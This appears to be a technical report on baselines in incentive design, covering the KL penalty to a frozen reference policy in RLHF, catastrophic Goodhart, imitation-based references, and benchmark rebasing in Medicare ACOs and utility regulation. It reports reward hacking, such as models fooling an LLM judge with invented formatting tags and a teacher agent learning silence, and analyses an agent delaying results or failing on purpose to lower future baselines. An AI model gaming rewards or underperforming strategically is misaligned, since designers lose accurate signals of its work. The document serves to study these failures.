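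According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on language-model agents looks for side effects during evaluation rather than training. An evaluator may not need a simulated world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) records every change an agent makes and counts as damage any that the designer hasn't authorised. The agent can't change this standard, and changes made by others don't count against it. But someone has to write the list of authorised changes for each task, and if the list leaves out a necessary change, the agent will be penalised for good work.

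## Using a fixed reference policy in language-model training

Impact penalties discourage an agent from changing its surroundings. In language-model training, designers often penalize the model for changing its own behaviour. They keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference policy, and reduce the reward as the trained model's answers drift from those the copy would have given. The baseline is independent in the sense that the model can't alter the copy. But like an impact penalty, this penalty grows with distance from the baseline, which encourages the model to stay close to it.

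### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a help-desk model, the procedure would be:

1. Train the model to imitate good answers written by people, and keep a frozen copy of the result.
2. Let the model write two answers to each of many customer questions, and ask people which one they prefer.
3. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score.
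4. Let the first model answer more questions, and adjust it so that answers with high scores become more likely.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry assumption, under which answer a beats answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An answer that scores one point more than another therefore wins about 73 per cent of the time.

The reward model has learned only from answers that the early model wrote, so its scores may be badly wrong for very different answers. Step 4 searches for high scores, including undeserved ones. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. The penalty is meant to keep the model producing answers that the reward model can still score reliably.

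A fixed reference policy also takes memory and computing time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set-up with four large models: the policy in training, the reward model, a critic that predicts future reward, and the reference policy, usually the checkpoint right after step 1. The reference policy's weights never change, but it has to process every answer once to supply its probabilities. Engineers often store it at lower numerical precision to save memory.

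### The objective and its solution

For a given question, training aims to maximise

average of r(a) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages, over the trained model's answers, the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is than under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference gives once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Any chance of giving an answer that the reference never gives would make the divergence infinite, so the trained model must never give such an answer either.

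To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states this result for tasks with many steps and bounded rewards.

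Suppose the help-desk model has two possible answers to a question. The reference gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e² = 0.739, while the first answer's stays at 0.9. The best policy therefore gives the second answer with probability 0.739 / 1.639, or about 0.45, even though its reward is higher.

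The reference policy also limits how far the best policy can move. Staying at the reference costs nothing and earns the reference's average reward, so the best policy must do at least as well after paying the penalty. That gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

In the example, the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.451, so the divergence can be at most 0.351 / 0.5 = 0.70 nats. The actual divergence is 0.41 nats.

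| β | Probability of the better answer | Divergence from the reference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats | 0.13 nats |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats | 0.70 nats |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 nats | 4.21 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats | 9.00 nats |

The limit applies to how far the model diverges from the reference policy, not to how much harm it does. If the reward for the second answer were mistaken, the model would move towards that answer in the same way.

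### A frozen model as a source of comparison answers

A designer can use a frozen model quite differently, by letting it answer the same question and subtracting its score:

reward = score of the policy's answer − score of the frozen model's answer

This is a baseline as the earlier sections use the term. It resembles a held-out group, except that both versions of the model can answer every training question. The designer can use it with or without the KL penalty.

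Subtracting the frozen model's average score on a question, c, from each answer's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The subtraction multiplies every answer's weight by the same number, exp(−c/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In the example, the frozen model scores 0.1 on average, so the two rewards become −0.1 and 0.9, and the better answer still has a probability of 0.45.

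The subtraction doesn't help GRPO either, because GRPO already compares each answer with the average of its group. If all eight answers in a group are scored against the same comparison answer, their scores and the group average fall by the same amount. The subtraction does make the average reward a useful measure of how far the policy has improved on the frozen model.

The result changes if the reward is a win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from the frozen reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the first answer in the example wins 47.7 per cent of the time and the second 70.8 per cent. The gap between the rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.23, and the best policy gives the better answer with probability only 0.15.

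Here the designer could restore the old result by lowering β to about 0.12. But a win rate can also reverse the order of two options, and no choice of β will fix that. Suppose the frozen model's answer is worth 2 points and the judge always picks the better answer. One style of answer is worth 3 points to every customer. Another is worth 7 points to half of them and 1 point to the rest, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. The second style is worth more on average (4 points against 3), but it beats the frozen model's answer only half the time, while the first style always beats it.

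A win rate also barely rewards further improvement once the policy is well ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, an answer 4 points better than the comparison wins 98.2 per cent of the time, and one 6 points better wins 99.8 per cent. A commission capped at 125 per cent of the goal has the same weakness.

The baseline can still depend on the policy if a judge sees the policy's answer and the reference answer side by side. The policy might learn to add a warning that other answers to this question are often wrong, which would lower the judge's opinion of the reference answer. Having the judge score each answer separately prevents this.

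### What the anchor buys and costs

Ackermann and colleagues tested the KL penalty on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and compared two types of reward. One was rule-based and compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was a grade from 1 to 5 from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the problem, the correct solution and the response to be graded. Both rewards included extra points for following the required format.

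These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Training | Rule-based reward, 0.5B | Rule-based reward, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model became almost useless. With the penalty, it reached 55.5 per cent, well above where it started. Ackermann and colleagues saw models get undeserved high grades from the judge by printing superfluous brackets and inventing formatting tags. In the smaller model's training, the judge's grades rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. The judge gave high grades even though it had the correct solution.

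With the rule-based reward, the penalty had much less to protect against. It lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

The formula for the best policy doesn't explain that loss. The experiments used β = 0.05 and gave up to 2 points for a correct answer, so under the formula the weight of a correct answer should rise by a factor of up to e⁴⁰, enough to outweigh almost any reference. But the formula assumes that training can move probability freely between answers, as if the model knew which ones were correct. Real training takes many small steps with a limited model, and the penalty opposes each one. A designer therefore has to measure the loss from a given β in a training run.

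The comparison puts the penalty at some disadvantage, because Ackermann and colleagues carried over β = 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it for maths and tried a second learning rate only for the other two methods. For the smaller model, they ran each experiment with three random seeds, and the results varied by only a few points. They report no such spread for the larger model, so although the gap between 1.9 and 55.5 per cent is large, its exact size is uncertain.

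The penalty helped more consistently with a learned reward model, the setting it was introduced for in RLHF. On general instructions, with β tuned for each model size, the penalty increased how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. The rate rose from 12.8 to 16.9 per cent for the smallest model, from 21.7 to 27.6 per cent for the middle one, and from 44.2 to 52.8 per cent for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

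Gradient regularization, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, did better than the KL penalty in all of these comparisons. It penalises the size of the training gradient and uses no reference policy. The penalty steers the model away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward. They acknowledge that the model could still settle on a broad region of wrong answers that all score well, but they did not observe this.

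### Why some laboratories dropped the penalty

Training on maths and programming often uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of the recent models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept it to make training more stable.

Removing the fixed reference is easier to justify when the reward comes from an exact check of a numerical answer. A learned reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. An exact check is just as accurate for an unusual solution as for a familiar one, so there is less reason to keep the policy near its starting point.

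The penalty also limits improvement most on problems that the reference policy rarely solves, where there is most to learn. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and β is 0.2. If the reference solves a problem in half of its attempts, the best policy under the penalty solves it 99 per cent of the time. If the reference solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy solves it only 1.5 per cent of the time. Training meant to produce new ways of reasoning has to make rare answers common, which the penalty discourages. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing time needed for the reference policy.

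*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports the view that the need to keep a policy close to a reference depends on the reward. With an ordinary learned reward, the policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than the one trained without it. With a pessimistic reward model, designed not to overrate answers, the policy trained without the penalty did better. That policy had moved a long way from the reference, so distance alone didn't indicate a problem.

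But verifiable rewards are not completely safe. In the rule-based GSM8K experiments, the smaller model without regularization focused too much on easy formatting points at the expense of correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a harder set of problems, with no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest fifth of problems but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest fifth. With gradient regularization, accuracy improved on both. They didn't test the KL penalty on MATH, so it is unclear whether it would have helped.

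A laboratory that uses only exact checks can reasonably start without a penalty and monitor accuracy on hard problems. If it also uses a language-model judge, for instance to grade explanations, it faces the conditions under which the larger model fell to 1.9 per cent.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

A small divergence from the reference doesn't always mean a small change in reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the measured reward into the true value of an answer plus an error, and considered the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Huge errors are then rare, but still common enough that a small divergence can change the measured reward a lot.

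They prove that the policy can then reach any average reward, however high, at a divergence as close to zero as desired. It does this by making extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose that under the reference, an answer's error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. Let the policy exceed t with probability 10/t instead, and otherwise behave as before:

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the policy | Rise in average reward | Divergence |
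|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 points | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 points | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 points | 0.00003 nats |

The reward stays high while the penalty disappears. If the true value of answers has no such extreme tail, such a small divergence can't improve it, so the whole gain in reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The formula for the best policy doesn't prevent this, because with heavy tails Z is infinite and no best policy exists.

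With thinner tails, the trick requires a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ under the reference policy, raising the average by 10 points in this way takes about 10 nats, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy's true value grow without bound.

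Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes large errors on mediocre answers but none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then yields nearly all mediocre ones with large positive errors.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores followed a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails, though one of the random-text tests was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, using an optimisation method. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1 per cent of the time would have diverged from the reference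 policy by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so worse ones may exist.

The theorem shows that harmful policies with tiny divergences exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0024 nats can change the average reward by at most 0.035. Bounding the reward isn't always sensible, though. If a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a loss at that limit.

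Bounding the reward also doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. The judge's grades in the GSM8K experiments had a maximum, and the model trained without a penalty still learned to fool the judge. The theorem concerns what a policy can do while staying very close to the reference policy, whereas most reward hacking seen so far involves moving far from it.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which rises much faster than the KL divergence when a policy greatly amplifies a rare answer. In the example above, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 in the first row to 0.0024 in the second, whereas a Rényi divergence of order 2 would rise from 11.5 to 16.1. The paper proves that limiting this divergence prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, although that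 class doesn't include tails as heavy as 1/t³.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a policy can stay close to a reference policy that imitates people and still behave very differently from those people. The KL penalty may therefore give a designer false reassurance, even if the reference policy learned from people who can be trusted.

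Suppose the help-desk staff would never give a customer someone else's password. Their answers can't prove this, so a model trained on them gives the password away once in 1,000 attempts. The model is still an excellent imitation, since its divergence from the staff on this question, KL(staff ‖ model), is only 0.001 nats. KL(policy ‖ staff) is infinite for any policy that ever gives the password away. But when the model is the reference, the penalty is based on KL(policy ‖ model), which is only 6.9 nats even for a policy that always gives it away. Training the imitator minimises KL(staff ‖ model), which barely increases when the model assigns small probabilities to things the staff never do, and the trained policy can amplify those probabilities.

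Better data helps less than one might expect. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the staff's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each explanation has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the event has never occurred, both fit any data equally well, and the counterpart is less plausible only because it takes more code. If the extra code is 20 bits long, the imitator must give the counterpart at least about a millionth of the original's weight, so a policy that follows the counterpart has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats.

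Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events become scarcer extremely slowly as training data grows. The result applies to an imitator that nobody could build, so it matters for practical systems only to the extent that good language models also assign non-negligible probability to simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

They looked for signs of this in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The more positive the student's replies sounded, the more reward the agent earned. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a penalty, because a penalty strong enough to restrain it also stopped it from learning.

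With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, each earning half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The first few silences used much of the budget. After those, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of what remained.

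Mixtral was another frozen model with changing inputs. Its predictions depended on the conversation so far, part of which the agent had written. The average divergence per word would mislead a designer who looked only at that figure, because a longer conversation lowers it without improving the agent's behaviour. With 10 nats, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 it was more common. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead.

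A language model that compared the transcripts chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time. The evidence is limited to seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. It shows that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't confirm the theory's claim that the most rewarding policies are simple.

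As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference, which would keep several plausible models of the staff and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these models gives revealing a password zero probability, so does the reference, and no policy with a finite penalty can reveal one. As long as the true model of the staff is among the plausible ones, a policy is guaranteed to be at least as close to the staff as it is to this reference.

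The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the policy asks a person for help, and under the theory's assumptions such requests become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute this reference for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues consider using a handful of separately trained models instead, but are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility.

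## Updating a frozen baseline without inviting gaming of the date

A frozen baseline goes out of date, so the designer eventually has to rebase it, which means replacing it with one estimated from newer data. The period those data cover is called the base period. An agent that knows when the base period falls also knows when good results will most reduce its later rewards, because they will raise the new baseline.

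### How a scheduled reset distorts timing

Suppose the help desk freezes the baseline for five years at a time, then resets it to the agent's result in the fifth year. The agent values a point next year at 0.95 of a point now.

If the agent finds a way to solve one extra case every year, the discovery would be worth 20 points today under a permanently frozen baseline. With resets, the agent earns the extra point each year only until the next reset adds the improvement to the baseline. With n years left before the reset, counting the current one, the agent keeps 1 − 0.95ⁿ of that value, which is 23 per cent for an improvement in the first year and 5 per cent for one in the last.

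An agent that can choose when to use a discovery will therefore wait. If it makes the discovery in year five, it gains 1 point by using it at once, but 4.3 points in today's terms by waiting until year six, just after the reset. The agent also gains more by waiting if it makes the discovery in year three or four, so the company would lose the benefit of many improvements for up to three years.

The agent can also do badly on purpose in the base year, which economists call padding when a company does it by inflating its costs. Dropping one case costs the agent 1 point. Each of the next five baselines is then lower by one, which is worth

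0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵ = 4.3 points

Under the moving baseline at the start of this report, an agent that failed deliberately regained only 0.79 points for each point it lost. Under a scheduled reset, it gains more than it loses because one year's result sets the baseline for five years.

Often the agent doesn't have to waste anything. It can leave a nearly finished case open until January, losing only the 5 per cent for waiting, and still gain the 4.3 points.

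A longer freeze strengthens the temptation to pad the base year. With ten years between resets, the same length as the term of Medicare's LEAD model, the agent would keep 40 per cent of a first-year improvement, but each unit of padding in a single base year would return 7.6 units.

### The Medicare Shared Savings Program

The older Medicare Shared Savings Program, which began in 2012, has rebased its benchmarks often enough for economists to study the effects. The most detailed analysis is Cappello's *Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2025), a job-market paper (a working paper that an economist circulates when applying for academic posts).

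#### The rules

Cappello describes two contracts for accountable care organisations (ACOs). Under the simpler one, an ACO receives up to half of the gap between its benchmark and its patients' costs, depending on its quality score, if the saving exceeds a minimum rate. Under the other, it can receive up to three quarters but must also pay for overspending.

For ACOs that joined before 2019, the first benchmark came from spending in the three years before they joined, weighted 10, 30 and 60 per cent. Agreements lasted three years, and the average of those years set the next benchmark. Since 2019, new agreements have lasted five years, and only the last three count towards the next benchmark.

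Medicare also moves the benchmark towards average spending in the ACO's region:

benchmark = (1 − w) × the ACO's own past spending + w × regional spending

The regional weight w depends on how long the ACO has taken part and whether its costs are above or below its region's. Medicare then adjusts the result for changes in prices and in patients' health.

The 2019 reform removed the first two years from the ratchet but increased the return on extra spending in the other three. Under the old rule with no regional weight, an extra dollar spent in the last year added a third of a dollar to each of three benchmarks, which is worth 90 cents at a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Under the new rule, it adds the same amount to each of five benchmarks and is worth $1.43. A regional weight above about 30 per cent reduces this to less than a dollar.

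#### Savings in years that don't count

Cappello compares each ACO's savings in years that count towards its next benchmark with its savings in years that don't. The savings rate (the gap between benchmark and spending as a share of the benchmark) was 0.94 percentage points higher in the uncounted years, or about 40 per cent of the average rate of 2.3 per cent. The regression uses 4,519 yearly observations and adjusts for the calendar year and for permanent differences between ACOs. Without the adjustment for permanent differences, the estimate falls to 0.34 points and is only weakly significant.

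An ACO that joined after the reform might have timed its entry to take advantage of the free years. Cappello therefore repeats the analysis with only the ACOs that joined before 2019, and the estimate hardly changes, at 0.91 points.

This is good evidence that ACOs respond to which years count towards the baseline, but abolishing rebasing would not necessarily raise savings by 40 per cent, because some ACOs may only be moving spending between years. If an ACO saved 0.56 points more in each of the two uncounted years and 0.38 points less in each of the three counted years, the gap would be 0.94 points and the total saving would be unchanged.

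Cappello also finds a gap of 1.8 points for ACOs that chose to extend a three-year agreement by a year, which dropped the first year from their next benchmark. This result is less convincing because, by Cappello's description, ACOs requested the extension when their agreement came up for renewal. The first year was over by then, so the extension could hardly have been their reason for cutting spending in it. ACOs that had spent unusually little in the first year also had the most to gain from dropping it.

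#### Who stays in the program

The regional adjustment weakens the ratchet because it gives the ACO's own spending less weight, but it also rewards ACOs that already spent less than their region. Suppose an ACO would spend $10,000 per patient without the program, its region spends $11,000, and w is one half. The benchmark is $10,500, so the ACO can collect $250 per patient without changing anything.

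The incentive may still make the ACO cut spending a little, but Medicare can lose money even then. If the ACO actually cuts spending by $250, its patients cost $9,750, and it receives half of the $750 gap, or $375. Medicare pays $10,125 in total, $125 more than if the ACO had never joined.

The odds that an ACO would leave more than tripled after the adjustment took effect. Among ACOs subject to the adjustment, the odds of leaving were about 70 per cent lower for those whose benchmark it raised than for those whose benchmark it lowered. This is what one would expect if low-cost ACOs stay because the bonus is easy to earn, while high-cost ones give up on earning it and leave.

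A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* warns of the opposite kind of selection, in which the program could become "a revolving door for inefficient ACOs" that improve only slightly but earn large bonuses because their benchmarks are inflated (quoted in AJMC, 2026). One program can have both problems, since historical benchmarks favour ACOs that used to be wasteful and regional benchmarks favour those that were already low-cost.

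#### The model and the proposed rule

To estimate what other rules would do, Cappello builds a model in which each ACO decides every year whether to take part and how hard to try to reduce spending. The ACO weighs this year's bonus against a lower benchmark later. Extra effort costs more as spending falls, and taking part has a fixed cost. Both costs differ between ACOs, partly for reasons not recorded in the data.

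In a simplified version, Medicare resets the benchmark every year, nobody can leave, and the ACO cares equally about all years. It then cuts spending by

w × s × μ / γ

where s is its share of savings, μ is what it would spend without the program, and γ measures how costly cuts are. With a benchmark that its own spending never affected, it would cut s × μ / γ. With a regional weight of 35 per cent, it therefore makes only 35 per cent of the cut, and with no regional weight it makes none.

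Cappello estimates the full model from data on actual ACOs, adds groups of providers that could have formed ACOs but didn't, and simulates three changes. The table shows the estimated effects as percentages of Medicare's total spending per patient under the current rules.

| Rule | Share taking part after six years | Spending on care | Bonuses | Total, 2025 version | Total, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
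| Current rules | 56.2% | – | – | – | – |
| No rebasing | 65.5% | −2.12% | +0.58% | −1.54% | −0.62% |
| No regional adjustment | 46.4% | +0.13% | −0.71% | −0.58% | −0.37% |
| Cappello's proposal | 58.7% | −2.86% | +0.73% | −2.13% | −1.13% |

The last column comes from slides that Cappello (2026) produced in March under the same title, and the other figures come from the 2025 paper. The estimated gains are much smaller in the slides, although the 0.94-point estimate is the same. Two of the reductions in spending on care are exactly one percentage point smaller, and Cappello doesn't explain why. The components of the −0.62 figure add up to −0.54.

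The two "no rebasing" scenarios also differ. The 2026 version uses regional spending alone as the benchmark. The 2025 version keeps the original benchmark but still compares the ACO's recent spending with its region's, so a dollar saved today raises the next benchmark. This does more than remove the ratchet, because it rewards the ACO twice for the same saving. The 2025 version's large estimate is therefore a poor guide to the gain from an independent baseline.

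Under Cappello's own proposal, the regional adjustment depends on whether the ACO has saved money. The 2026 version is:

| | ACO has reduced its spending | ACO has not reduced its spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper than its region | Apply the regional adjustment, which raises the benchmark | Use its own past spending |
| More expensive than its region | Use its own past spending | Apply the regional adjustment, which lowers the benchmark |

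An ACO gets the higher of the two possible benchmarks if it has saved, and the lower one otherwise. In the earlier example, the ACO would get the $10,500 benchmark only if it reduced its spending, and would otherwise get about $10,000.

This creates a sharp threshold. An ACO just short of it could gain about $500 on its benchmark by saving one more dollar per patient, while one far past it would still lower its next benchmark with every further saving. Chance variation in patients' costs would also put some ACOs on the wrong side of the threshold. The proposal may still improve on the current rules, but its estimate fell from 2.13 to 1.13 per cent between versions, so it depends heavily on the details of the model. In July 2026, CMS also proposed revisions to the program that it expects to encourage participation, according to Early (2026), in *Why CMS’ Shared Savings proposals matter for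 ACO growth*.

### Padding by electricity companies

Regulated utilities have faced scheduled resets for decades. Under a price cap, a regulator fixes the price for several years, lets the company keep what it saves, and then reviews its costs. In *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, Di Tella and Dyck (2008) studied electricity distributors in Chile, which were reviewed every four years. The distributors' costs fell as a share of revenue after price caps began, but each time, strong initial reductions reversed around the next review.

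Costs might rise before a review for an innocent reason, such as maintenance that follows the same cycle, so Di Tella and Dyck looked at share prices. They estimated the costs an investor who didn't know the review dates would expect, then checked how the share price reacted when a company's reported costs differed from that estimate. Unexpectedly high costs usually lowered the share price but raised it during reviews, as one would expect if investors believed that higher reported costs would let the company charge higher prices later.

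The effect weakened over time. This evidence shows that investors saw an advantage in high costs at reviews, but not whether the companies wasted money or just brought forward spending they would have needed anyway.

German network regulation uses a single base year. Bundesnetzagentur's *The main tools of incentive regulation in Germany* explains that, in the second-last year before a new regulatory period, the regulator examines each operator's costs using its accounts for the last full financial year. The base year therefore ends two years before the new revenue cap begins. If the cap lasts five years and the regulator accepts all the costs, a euro of padding in the base year still returns about €3.90, compared with €4.30 if the cap began immediately.

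In *Incentive regulation*, Hellwig, Schober and Cabral compared German electricity distributors under stronger and weaker forms of this regulation. Distributors with weaker incentives accumulated more costs in the base year, and the difference was greatest among the most efficient quarter, at about 10 per cent of total costs. Hellwig and colleagues interpret this as efficient companies hiding among less efficient ones because they fear a tougher target, much as the help-desk agent stopped at 65 cases to avoid a higher baseline.

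However, some base-year spending is useful. DIW Econ's *Investment behaviour of electricity and gas network operators*, an expert opinion for the regulator, found that incentive regulation had not reduced investment, and that investment by electricity distributors had even risen slightly, mainly because of the base year. If a company replaces a transformer in the base year instead of the year after, customers still get a new transformer, but the base year can overstate normal costs even though every invoice is genuine.

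Bundesnetzagentur (2025) has decided to keep base-year reviews for gas networks and electricity distributors beyond 2027, with a shorter regulatory period. Shortening a period from five years to three would reduce the return on a euro of padding from €3.90 to about €2.40. A company would also keep only 14 per cent of a permanent saving made in the first year, down from 23 per cent.

### Averaging over more years

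The simplest remedy is to use a longer base period. If the last three years count equally, a unit of padding in the final year returns 4.3/3 = 1.43, so it is still profitable. If the last five count equally, it returns 4.3/5 = 0.86 and is no longer profitable. Padding in the final year is profitable if that year's weight exceeds 1/4.3, or about 23 per cent, so a five-year average that gives the final year a weight of 40 per cent would still reward it.

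Averaging also changes when the agent prefers to make permanent improvements. These are the shares it keeps:

| Year of the improvement | Only the last year counts | Last three years count equally | All five years count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 22% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% | 22% |

With three base years, the worst time to improve is the first year, because the improvement then appears in all three. The timing hardly matters with five base years, since an improvement in the last year raises the next baseline by only a fifth of its size and the rest is added at the following reset.

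The agent can still gain by delaying results until after a reset. If all five years count equally, postponing one solved case from year five to year six loses the agent 0.05 points, lowers the next five baselines by 0.2 each, and raises the five after that by 0.2 each. Because the reduction comes first, the agent ends up 0.14 points ahead. That may not be worth the effort for one case, but an agent that could postpone hundreds would do so. The designer can check for postponement by looking at cases that closed just before and just after the reset.

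A longer base period also makes the baseline lag further behind a changing rate. If the normal rate rises by 2 cases a year, a baseline based on the last year alone is 2 cases too low in the first year of the new period and 10 too low in the fifth. A five-year average is 6 cases too low in the first year and 14 too low in the fifth. But averaging reduces the effect of luck. With 100 cases a year, the five-year average cuts the baseline's standard deviation from 4.9 cases to 2.2.

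A company may also distort how much it sells if its revenue, rather than its price, is capped. *Monopoly regulation through cost-based revenue caps employing a base year approach* shows that a monopolist may supply too much in the base year to earn more later. In that model, adding a suitable price cap always improves welfare, and under some conditions it produces the best possible outcome.

### Letting the agent keep each gain for a fixed time

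A designer can remove most of the timing problem by letting the agent keep every gain for the same number of years, whenever the reset comes. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) does this for network companies' operating costs. *Efficiency Benefit Sharing Scheme* (2025), a summary of the rules by the network company Powerlink, explains that the AER sets a yearly cost allowance at the start of each period, which usually lasts five years.

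Before the next period, the AER calculates the company's efficiency gains and losses from the current one, then adds or subtracts carryover payments. Under the AER's *Efficiency Benefit Sharing Scheme* (2013), the company keeps each gain or bears each loss for the carryover period after it occurs, usually five years.

For example, suppose a company finds a way to save $1 million a year, and the next allowance falls by the full $1 million. Counting the year in which it makes the saving, it then benefits for six years:

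| Year of the saving | Years kept before the reset | Years of carryover payments | Share kept without the scheme | Share kept with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 19% | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 14% | 26% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5% | 26% |

The scheme also makes padding unprofitable. If the company wastes $1 million in year five, its allowance rises by $1 million in each of the next five years. But the overspend counts as a loss, so a carryover charge of $1 million cancels the increase each year. The company's return to normal spending in year six counts as a gain, which earns it one carryover payment of $1 million in year eleven. That payment is worth only $735,000 in year-five terms, so the company loses $265,000.

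This works only if the regulator treats increases and decreases alike. If it paid carryovers for gains but waived them for losses, the company could collect the higher allowance without paying the charge.

The main drawback is that the company has a weak incentive to cut costs, because it keeps only about a quarter of each saving, whereas a permanently frozen baseline would let it keep everything. To raise the share to half, the regulator would have to let the company keep each gain for 14 years, and customers would wait that long for lower prices. The scheme also prolongs losses from bad luck. If a new tax raises costs by $1 million a year just before a reset, the company bears the increase for six years instead of one. The regulator can exclude such costs, but the company then has a reason to argue that more of its costs are beyond its control.

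Energy Networks Australia's *Consumer benefits resulting from the AER’s incentive schemes* estimates that this scheme and two others, which cover investment and reliability, produced gains worth $18.6 billion, of which consumers received 72 per cent. The estimate comes from the industry's own association. It counts spending below forecast as an efficiency gain, so if the forecasts were too high, part of the gain is not real. It also does not separate the effect of the carryovers from that of the other two schemes.

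### Random reset dates

A designer can also keep the agent from knowing in advance which year will set the baseline. After each year's results are final, a public lottery determines whether they become the new baseline. If the chance is 0.2 each year, the baseline resets every five years on average.

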